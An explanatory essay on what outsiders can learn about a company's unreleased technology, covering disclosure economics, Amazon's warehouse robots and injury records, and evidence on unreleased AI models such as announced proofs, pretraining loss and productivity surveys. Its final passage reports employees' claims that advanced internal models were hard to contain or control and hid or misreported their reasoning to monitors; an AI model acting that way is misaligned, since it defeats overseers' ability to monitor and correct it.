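Doubt about the motive would stop the unravelling even if disclosure were free. With c = 0, both cut-offs move to 0.5 and half of all firms still stay silent. If outsiders think a firm is three times as likely to want to look weak as to look strong, they should then raise their estimate of a silent firm to about 0.63, so they can learn something about a firm's technology from its incentives.

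The fixed cost is a convenient assumption, and Smith notes the common criticism that the cost should depend on the firm's value. Disclosing a better robot presumably gives more away. Suppose instead that disclosure costs a fixed share of v, and that the silent firms range in value from 0 to T. The most capable of them gets T/2 by staying silent and T minus the cost by disclosing. If the cost is 40% of v, it discloses, and so does the next firm down, until every firm has disclosed. If the cost is 60%, no firm discloses. There is no longer a cut-off at 0.4, and a modest change in cost can replace full disclosure with complete silence.

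The firm may also not know what v is. Smith presents another model by Dye, from 1985, in which some managers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. In the example, if outsiders think there is an even chance that the firm has never measured its technology, a firm that wants to look strong will stay silent when v is below about 0.41, even if disclosure costs nothing. It is quite realistic that a firm has not measured its technology, since it can run a machine every day without testing how well it would do under good conditions.

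### Investors, rivals and regulators at once

A firm's public statement about its technology reaches several audiences at once. Investors may pay more for the shares if they believe the technology is strong, and engineers may be keener to work there, which is why Amazon brought working robots to a trade show in 2014. But rivals who conclude that the technology works may start to copy it, and regulators may start to ask questions.

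These pressures can cancel out, leaving a firm that cares a great deal about each audience with almost nothing to gain from a public statement. Suppose that each unit of estimated capability gains the firm 1 through its share price and loses it 0.6 through the reactions of rivals and regulators, for a net gain of 0.4. The published details also help copiers, which costs the firm 0.2, as much as it gains from half a unit of estimated capability. With 0.5 in place of c, the cut-off 2c is 1, and the firm stays silent whatever its capability.

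Whether a firm discloses good news depends largely on how rivals would react. Smith distinguishes good news that encourages competitors from good news that discourages them. If a firm shows that a robot can pick up random objects, other firms learn that the problem is solvable and may try it themselves, so the firm has a reason to keep quiet. If it shows that its costs are low for reasons nobody can copy, rivals may cut back, so it has a strong reason to publicise the fact. Amazon's statements fit this distinction fairly well. It publicised its fast order times but withheld the cost of a robot, which would have helped a competitor decide whether to build one.

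A model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990), which Smith also covers, adds a potential competitor deciding whether to enter the market. If the competitor would probably enter anyway, the established firm discloses its information to please its investors. It tends to stay silent when disclosure would change the competitor's decision.

A firm may do best by never commenting. In the worked example, outsiders' estimates average 0.5 across all firms under any disclosure rule, because outsiders are right on average. Firms that want to look strong disclose 60% of the time, at a cost of 0.2 each time, so they spend an average of 0.12 without raising the average estimate. Smith points out that such a firm would prefer to commit in advance to disclosing nothing. Amazon's standard reply to analysts' questions about Kiva worked somewhat like such a commitment.

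If a firm reports its capabilities to a regulator that keeps the report confidential, rivals learn nothing from it, and the firm avoids most of the competitive harm of disclosure. The firm may still want to look weak to the regulator, so a voluntary report could be selective.

Evidence from company reporting supports part of this theory. Smith cites studies in which firms frequently redacted contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, and managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts, places and times on calls with analysts. But managers also publish bad news more often than these models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but managers may also fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. The cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts of how often firms disclose.

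### How well secrecy works

Rivals may learn about a technology even when a firm tries to keep it secret. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research executives from 130 lines of business in American manufacturing. They rated how well various methods protect the advantage from an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new processes, secrecy averaged 4.31 and patents 3.52. For new products, patents averaged 4.33 and secrecy 3.57. Being first was rated higher than either, at 5.11 for processes and 5.41 for products.

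Levin and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference. A firm wants to advertise a new product and sell it to customers, which lets others examine it, but it can use a new process privately. They add that firms may avoid patenting a process because the patent would disclose it. By this reasoning, secrecy about Kiva's robot became easier and more useful when Amazon bought the company, because the same machine went from being a product to being part of Amazon's process for filling orders.

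These scores are opinions, and executives in the same industry often disagreed. One person's 4 may be another's 5. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, which excluded most startups. But later evidence points the same way. In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing, publishing the results in 2000. On average the laboratories judged secrecy effective for about half of their process innovations, and patents for less than a quarter. They rated secrecy about as effective for products, so the contrast that Levin and colleagues found had faded.

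Secrecy also ranked ahead of patents in a 2008 US government survey of about 40,000 companies, many of them outside manufacturing. According to R&D World, 14% of businesses reported that trade secrets were important. Lab Manager's *U.S.-located businesses report on how important protecting intangible assets is to successful* gives 4% for utility patents, which cover inventions. Both percentages are low because most companies do little research.

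### How long a secret lasts

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for a study published in 1985. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. His averages combine products and processes, and a process that a firm uses only on its own premises may well take longer to leak.

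Even a firm that knows how a rival's product works needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that no patent contained. Firms also told Mansfield that patenting two of their unpatented products would have made imitation cheaper and faster by revealing what they were keeping secret.

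Levin and colleagues asked how long a rival would need to duplicate a major new unpatented process. The typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries, a year or less in 22, and three to five years in 17. The three and a half years between Amazon's purchase of Kiva and the similar system in Germany were therefore longer than typical but not remarkable.

Mansfield's finding is consistent with how little the public knew about Kiva a year after the purchase, because he measured what rivals knew about how a technology worked. Rivals could understand that well without knowing how fast or reliable the technology was, and they had no reason to publish what they had learned.

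### Which routes captive use closes

Levin and colleagues also asked how firms learn about a competitor's technology. The scores below are theirs, and the last column describes what happens to each route when the owner stops selling.

| Route | New processes | New products | After sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 | Open |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 | Closed |
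| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 | Closed, except for units already sold |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 | Open if the owner lets staff take part |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 | Open |
| Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 | Open if the owner patents |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 | Open |

When a firm uses a technology only in-house, outsiders lose two of the better ways to learn about it. Reverse engineering scores 4.07 even for processes, because a finished product can reveal how it was made. How much it reveals varies a great deal between technologies, and a parcel from an Amazon warehouse reveals almost nothing about the robot that carried the shelf.

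The table omits customers, who learn nothing new once sales end but keep what they already know. Suppliers are harder to cut off, since even a machine built only for in-house use needs motors, sensors and batteries, and the firms that make them usually serve other clients too. Grohmann's engineers, for example, presumably knew a good deal about Daimler and BMW as well as Tesla. A firm that buys such a supplier can keep its own secrets from reaching other clients and may also learn some of theirs.

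A firm that stops selling its technology can still leak it through its staff. In 43 of the 130 industries that Levin and colleagues studied, hiring a rival's researchers and talking to its employees were among the best ways to learn about a new process, so ending sales in those industries would do relatively little to stop leaks. Kiva's former staff and customers both founded robot companies. An owner can make such moves riskier by suing over patents. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) found that semiconductor firms with a record of such suits lost significantly less knowledge when their inventors left, particularly to startups. The effect was about as strong in California as in other states, despite California's reputation for open exchange between engineers.

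Independent research received the highest score for both processes and products. One executive told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own projects in other areas. A competitor with a good laboratory can therefore learn a lot about a captive technology without getting anything from its owner. Regulators and academic researchers seldom have such laboratories or hire the owner's engineers, so they can remain ignorant of a technology that the owner's rivals understand quite well.

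## What workplace injury records showed about Amazon's robots

Employers in the United States must record work injuries that need more than first aid, and larger employers must report the totals to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Amazon still had to do this after it bought Kiva and kept the robots for itself, because the rules apply whatever machines a firm uses and whether or not it sells them. Regulators and researchers, who seldom have a rival's laboratories or contacts, could therefore hope to get injury figures for individual warehouses.

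### The forms and who can see them

*Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020) describes the three forms on which employers record injuries. Form 300 is a log of every injury, including the part of the body and the object or substance that caused the harm. Form 301 gives more detail about each case. Form 300A is a yearly summary for one site. It counts the injuries that led to days off work, those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties, and other recordable cases. It also gives the site's average headcount and total hours worked, so readers can calculate an injury rate and compare warehouses of different sizes. But the summary has no entry for machinery and doesn't show which warehouses have robots.

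Employers must display a summary of their injury records at the workplace for three months a year and give copies of the records to current and former employees who ask. Employers may not make employees promise to limit how they use the records. The figures were harder for the general public to get. In 2016 OSHA planned to post the summaries online. In 2018 it said it would wait about four years to post them so that it could first use them to choose sites for inspection, and in 2019 it called them confidential.

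The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom that publishes as Reveal, sued the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, for Amazon's injury summaries. An Amazon vice-president told the court that outsiders could use the totals to profile injury trends at individual warehouses. Amazon was also concerned that injury figures can affect its insurance rates, Courthouse News reported. Neither reason had much to do with the robots' design. The judge ruled for the journalists in July 2020, partly because Amazon had to display the same figures to a large workforce. That September, after two similar rulings in other cases, OSHA posted employers' summaries for 2016 to 2018 (OSHA, *U.S. Department of Labor Releases Work-Related Injury and Illness Data*, 2020).

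### Reveal's two investigations

Reveal had already found another way to get the records, by telling Amazon workers how to request them. In November 2019 it published results for 23 of the company's 110 US fulfilment centres. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, which reprints the articles, puts the centres' combined rate for 2018 at 9.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with a warehousing industry average of 4. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off work or restricted duties. Most of the warehouses with the highest rates had robots. But the sample depended on which workers came forward, and Amazon ignored or only partly answered at least a dozen requests.

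At Tracy, the California warehouse that Amazon had shown to journalists in 2014, the rate rose from 2.9 in 2015 to 11.3 in 2018. Reveal attributed the increase to the introduction of robots. But Tracy already had more than 1,500 robots in November 2014, so it was using them in both years. Amazon had also become more diligent about recording injuries after OSHA cited it in 2015 for leaving dozens out of the log at a New Jersey warehouse. Better records may therefore explain some of the increase, and higher quotas or less experienced staff could also have contributed.

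The second investigation, in September 2020, relied on leaked company records. AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), a copy of the investigation's article, describes weekly injury figures from more than 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019 and monthly reports to safety managers. Amazon's fulfilment centres recorded 14,000 serious injuries in 2019, or 7.7 per 100 workers. That rate was a third higher than in 2016 and nearly double the industry's. Most warehouses were of the type that handles small and medium-sized items, and within that type the serious injury rate over the four years was more than 50% higher at sites with robots than at sites without them.

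Reveal attributed the gap to the pace of work. Workers who fetched items on foot had scanned about 100 an hour, while Amazon expected up to 400 at robotic warehouses. It gave a final warning to an Oregon worker who reached 98.45% of a target of 385 small or 350 medium items an hour. The leaked reports also covered trials of rotating workers between jobs to reduce repetitive strain. Rotation had shown promise in reducing injuries, but half of the trial sites stopped it during the week of Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. In 2019 that week had nearly 400 serious injuries, the most of any week that year, which OSHA's yearly summaries could not have shown.

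Amazon said its injury rates were high because it recorded injuries thoroughly and was cautious about sending injured people back to work. It also disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Workers' Injury Rate Higher Than Industry Average, Report Says* (2020) reported that Amazon denied misleading anyone. Thorough recording could explain why Amazon's rates were higher than its competitors', but not easily why they were higher at its warehouses with robots than at its others, unless those with robots kept better records. When Reveal asked about the gap between its warehouses, Amazon repeated that robots were making jobs safer.

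Public data later supported the leaked figures. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021), a report by a coalition of four labour unions, used records that employers had submitted to OSHA. Its figures for all of Amazon's warehouses in 2019 give a rate of 7.8 serious injuries per 100 workers, close to Reveal's 7.7. Among warehouses for small and medium-sized items, the rate was about 54% higher at sites with robots (7.9) than at sites without (5.1). The unions had an interest in the result, but anyone can check the injury counts. It is harder to check which sites had robots, because employers don't report that on the forms.

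According to the same report, the pandemic led Amazon to stop disciplining warehouse workers for being slow in March 2020, and it brought back a revised version of its speed targets in October. Injury rates that year were only 14% higher at robotic sites than at other sites. The robots were still there, so the smaller gap suggests that the speed targets had caused much of the difference. But the pandemic changed many other things in the warehouses, and the 14% figure seems to cover all recordable injuries, while the 54% figure covers only serious ones.

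### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), published in *ILR Review*, found that robots in Amazon's warehouses were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. The data covered more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

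The working paper, by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), lists "difference-in-differences-in-differences" among its keywords. An ordinary difference-in-differences study compares how much two groups change over the same period, so lasting differences between them, such as building size, cancel out. The third difference adds another contrast, which in this case may have been between busy and ordinary periods, since minor injuries rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays. The method cannot remove the effect of a change made only at robotic warehouses, such as a new policy on injured workers. The researchers must also have used more than OSHA's yearly summaries, which don't identify robotic sites or separate busy weeks from quiet ones.

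Burtch and colleagues explain both results by how robots change the job. Robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, which can cause falls and broken bones, and leave people with faster, more repetitive work, which causes strains. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), people at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" but described targets that were two to three times as high in some cases. Workers who post online may not be typical, but their accounts of the pace agree with Reveal's.

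### Why the results differ

The studies define a bad injury differently. Suppose a worker strains a shoulder and spends two weeks on desk duty. Reveal and the unions count the injury as serious because the worker's duties changed. Burtch and colleagues count it as non-severe because the worker missed no work. Robots could therefore reduce severe injuries as Burtch and colleagues define them while increasing serious injuries as Reveal and the unions define them.

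A rough calculation suggests that the definitions are not the whole explanation. In 2019, by the Strategic Organizing Center's figures, Amazon's warehouses had 5.1 injuries per 100 workers that led to time off and 2.7 that led to lighter duties. If a warehouse with those rates installed robots, a 40% decrease would bring the first rate down to 3.1 and a 77% increase would bring the second up to 4.8. The total, which is what Reveal counted, would hardly change. For it to rise by half, the warehouse would need to start with more than three light-duty injuries for each one that led to time off. Amazon's warehouses overall had almost twice as many injuries with time off as with lighter duties, though the sites without robots may have had a different mix.

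Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how the studies compared warehouses. Reveal and the unions compared average injury rates at different buildings, and those with robots may have been more dangerous for other reasons. Around New York, for example, each robotic site took on 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers before Prime Day in 2019, which Amazon's safety staff called a high-risk situation. The method used by Burtch and colleagues should remove lasting differences between sites, so their estimate is probably a better measure of the robots' effect.

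Their estimate also has a weakness, because Amazon could influence which category an injury fell into. In 2019 it introduced "temporary light duty", which gave injured employees other work so they did not need time off. Some tagged photos to train Amazon's machine-learning software, and Amazon lent others to charities. In August that year, its safety director for robotic warehouses wrote that the scheme could cut both the number of injuries requiring time off and the cost of compensating workers by 70%. But Amazon told members of Congress that it did not create light-duty work.

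If robotic warehouses adopted the scheme sooner or more fully than others, their recorded severe injuries would have fallen and their recorded non-severe injuries would have risen, even if people were hurt just as badly as before. Burtch and colleagues found this pattern. The scheme is unlikely to explain all of their result, because their data begin three years before it did, but it could have made both effects look larger.

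Amazon has since said that its robotics sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, both for all recordable injuries and for those that led to time off work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because Amazon seems to have compared all its robotics sites with all its other sites, which include warehouses for large and heavy goods, while Reveal and the unions compared only warehouses for smaller items. The robots or the targets may also have changed by then. Studies from the earlier period agree that robots came with faster work and more minor injuries, but they don't settle whether the robots caused more injuries that keep people off work.

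### What the Senate committee added

In June 2023 Senator Bernie Sanders, then chair of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, opened an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. His staff's report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), shows how little a company may hand over when a committee asks for documents. Amazon produced 285 documents in 18 months, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Sanders's staff interviewed 135 people.

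The report describes two internal studies that outsiders could not have found in OSHA's data. Project Soteria, which Amazon began in 2020, found that two temporary pandemic policies, the pause in discipline for slow work and extra time off, both lowered the risk of injury. This finding, from a team with access to Amazon's own records, supports the idea that speed targets caused much of the gap in the unions' data. The team asked to make the policies permanent, but senior managers refused because they feared it would hurt productivity and on-time delivery. A second team later suggested that injuries were due to workers' "frailty", and Amazon told the committee that this team's analysis was accurate.

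The other study, Project Elderwand, calculated in 2021 how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon tested how a limit on repetitions would affect customers and decided not to introduce one. According to the report, workers continued to far exceed the number Elderwand had calculated. Both projects studied how fast people worked, which robots affect, but neither measured the robots' performance.

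Sanders had criticised Amazon for years, and most of the committee's evidence came from workers who chose to contact it, so the report's general account of the warehouses may be one-sided. But its findings about the two projects concern Amazon's own research, which is harder to dismiss. The report also says that Amazon's on-site clinics delayed sending injured people to outside doctors and treated many of them in-house. Since first aid alone doesn't make an injury recordable, this would lower the official injury rates. It could also distort comparisons between warehouses, because only some have clinics.

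Comparing Amazon with the industry average understates how much more often its workers are injured, because Amazon employs so many warehouse workers that its own injuries raise the average. In 2023 the injury rate at its warehouses was over 30% above the industry average, but its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in the rest of the industry.

### From injuries to what the robots could do

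Injury rates depend on the whole workplace, including its robots, targets, staff and clinics. If the rate at robotic sites falls, the robots may have improved, but Amazon may also have lowered its targets or put more injured people on light duty.

The picking targets provide a little more evidence of the robots' capability. A target of 385 items an hour means one item about every nine seconds, so the robots had to bring shelves fast enough to keep up. This sets only a low minimum for their speed, since a worker can take several items from one shelf. Staples' workers had already picked faster than that with Kiva's robots by 2012. Someone who knew only Amazon's targets for 2019 could not have told whether the robots had improved since the purchase.

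The hours worked could be more useful than the injury counts. If outsiders also knew how many items each warehouse shipped, they could calculate the labour per item and compare sites with and without robots. OSHA's forms don't include output, so outsiders would need that figure from Amazon or a leak.

All of this evidence came late. OSHA inspectors warned Amazon about repetitive strain at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey in December 2015, but Reveal did not publish its first warehouse injury rates until almost four years later. Burtch and colleagues' article appeared in 2025, but its data ended in 2020, and by 2022 Amazon was already describing newer robots such as Proteus. The Department of Labor's internal watchdog found that OSHA itself had "limited visibility" into warehouse injuries because it collected little data and did not effectively enforce the reporting rules (Department of Labor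 OIG, 2023).

The data have improved since then. Since 2024, OSHA's *Final Rule to Improve Tracking* has required sites with 100 or more employees in certain industries to submit details of individual injuries every year. If an entry lists a robot as the object that hurt someone, outsiders can tell without a leak that the warehouse has robots. The strains that seem to increase with robots will still be hard to track, because OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements; Withdrawal* dropped a plan to give such injuries their own column in the log.

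## What can be learned about unreleased AI models from outside

Outsiders could learn something about Amazon's robots from injury records because the robots changed the work of people who could get hurt. An AI model that only its developer uses leaves less evidence, so outsiders have to judge it from what the developer announces, what employees tell journalists, and what the company spends on chips and buildings. Most of this evidence gives, at best, a lower bound on what the model can do. Regulators would often prefer an upper bound, because they want to know that a model cannot yet do something dangerous.

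### Results that companies announce

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator maps at least one line into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that such lines help mathematicians break an operator into simpler pieces. The open question was whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. Anthropic's paper constructs an operator for which it does not.

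Outsiders could check this result unusually well because Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a proof about those would not have been new.

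The proof sets a firm lower bound on what Anthropic's researchers and models can do together, but a less firm one on what the model can do alone. Anthropic credits the proof to an internal research version of its model Claude and says its staff's part was to read and confirm the proof and improve its presentation. Outsiders can't see how the staff chose the problem, how much computing time the model needed, or how many other problems it failed to solve.

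Outsiders can't tell how reliable a model is from an announced success unless they also know how often it failed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem and its developer tries it on 200 of them. It will solve at least one about 87% of the time, and the announcement will look the same as one about a model that nearly always succeeds.

Credit is even harder to divide when a person and a model work together. In November 2026 Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture more than 150 years old about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes the proof as his work with Claude's help. Other mathematicians can check every line of such a proof and still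 not know whether the person or the model had the main idea.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders far less to check in a joint statement on cryptography, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm. The companies will not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

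A "weakness" can be anything from a flaw that slightly reduces the work needed to break a code to one that makes breaking it practical, so the statement gives only a vague lower bound on what the models can do. Without dates, outsiders also can't tell how long the models have had this ability.

There are still good reasons to believe the statement. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, and three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), cited the discoveries in a warning on 2 December. Both companies are also moving their own systems to newer cryptographic standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which suggests they consider the findings serious. But while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice, the three-agency statement reported no immediate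 and widespread threat.

The companies had a better reason for secrecy than Amazon did, since details could help attackers. They consulted officials on "what to disclose and when", so the models may have found more than the companies announced. Any company's announced results set only a lower bound on what it has achieved.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Regular measurements leave a company less room to pick its best moments. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives figures on how well the company's models had learned to predict text. Models learn this in pretraining, the first stage of training, by repeatedly guessing the next token (a word or part of a word).

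Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

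Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If the loss is L, the typical probability (the geometric mean of the p values) is e^(−L).

OpenAI gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. OpenAI also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 (a typical probability of 47%) started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 (about 50%).

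Two days later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out of the fit an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the chart. Its data point may be the most useful one for outsiders, because it puts an unreleased model on the same scale as the released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a further gap between GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has released, and the internal model.

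Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the test text comes from the company's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A company has little reason to accept that disadvantage for made-up figures. But he was arguing that the industry should use this measure for shared safety standards, so OpenAI had an interest in showing that the measure tracks progress well.

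Mowshowitz lists some technical doubts about the chart. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement. OpenAI also admits that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

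Even an accurate figure for pretraining loss is a poor guide to a model's capability. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. OpenAI made most of that progress in the later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Those stages include teaching models to reason at length before answering.

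In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two broad capability indices stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output.

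A published loss therefore sets no upper bound on what a model can do, and it supports a lower bound only by comparison with another model. OpenAI's internal model predicts text better than GPT-6.2 does, so it can presumably do at least as much after similar further training. Outsiders can't tell from the loss how much more it can do. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart appeared, nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

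### Mythos Preview and the fourfold claim

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity partners it had chosen. Other outsiders could read the model's system card, in which Anthropic described its own tests, but they could not test the model themselves.

Outsiders learned the price of Mythos, which would not have had one if Anthropic had used it only internally. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor and took this as some evidence that it was about five times larger. Larger models do cost more to run, but Anthropic may also have charged more because the model was scarce or because customers were willing to pay more.

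Outsiders could also compare Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, with a rival's public one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, rated GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer judged it about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. Mythos was therefore probably not far ahead of publicly available models in cyber capabilities.

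Mythos's overall lead seems to have been larger. Mowshowitz concluded in *GPT-5.6*, from the system card of a later OpenAI model, that the model still fell short of Mythos. Outsiders also disagreed about how far Mythos had moved ahead of earlier models. Todd reported that their estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version gave more weight to coding and autonomous tasks. If Mythos had been on general sale, Epoch could have tested it to find its actual score on Epoch's index.

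The system card also contained one of the few public figures for AI R&D automation. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research group, objected that nobody outside could tell what this meant. It set out several possible meanings:

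- Everyone at the company might as well be working four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding, but without AI.
- The company might as well have four times as many similar employees without AI. This is worth much less, because extra people have to divide the work and coordinate.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if much of that work was of little value and staff did it only because AI made it easy.

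Redwood's guess for the first meaning was about 1.55, with low confidence. It also showed why the choice of meaning matters. In its model, the speed of research is the speed of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power available for experiments to the power 0.45. If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. If labour became only 1.55 times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

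Anthropic was much more cautious. It wrote that doubling the overall rate of progress would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. In Redwood's model, a 5.3-fold gain would be enough. Redwood admits that its exponents are uncertain, but Anthropic had not published the reasoning behind its figure, so outsiders couldn't tell which estimate was more accurate.

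The survey was weak evidence. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the survey as an informal, voluntary Slack poll with 130 responses. Todd pointed out that the heaviest users of AI were probably the most likely to answer, and that programmers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

The trend in such answers may be more reliable than their level, because people who exaggerate may do so by a similar factor each time. Staff who have just received an exciting new model may not, however. In February, Anthropic's researchers put the average gain from the previous model, Opus 4.6, at 2.5 times. The newer figure of 4 is a geometric mean, which is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the rise was, if anything, larger than it looks.

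Productivity is an effect of capability, so even an exact productivity figure would not have measured how capable Mythos was. In a second internal survey, Anthropic asked 18 researchers a more direct question, whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its supporting software. The other 13 were apparently less optimistic. This is one of the few published hints of an upper bound on the model's capability, but it rests on quick judgements, and Anthropic suspected that further discussion would have lowered the numbers.

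OpenAI has published similar figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. This figure measures how much they used the machines, and a day of machine work may be worth much less than a researcher's day.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared the length of task that models could complete with 80% success, and the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of figures may be right, because real work is messier than a benchmark. The internal figures are a good reason not to infer productivity gains directly from test scores, but they don't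 show what the same models could do under good conditions.

### What employees told Axios

Employees know things that their company has not published. Mills's article, which the news site Axios published on 24 November 2026, had more than two dozen sources. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones and were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

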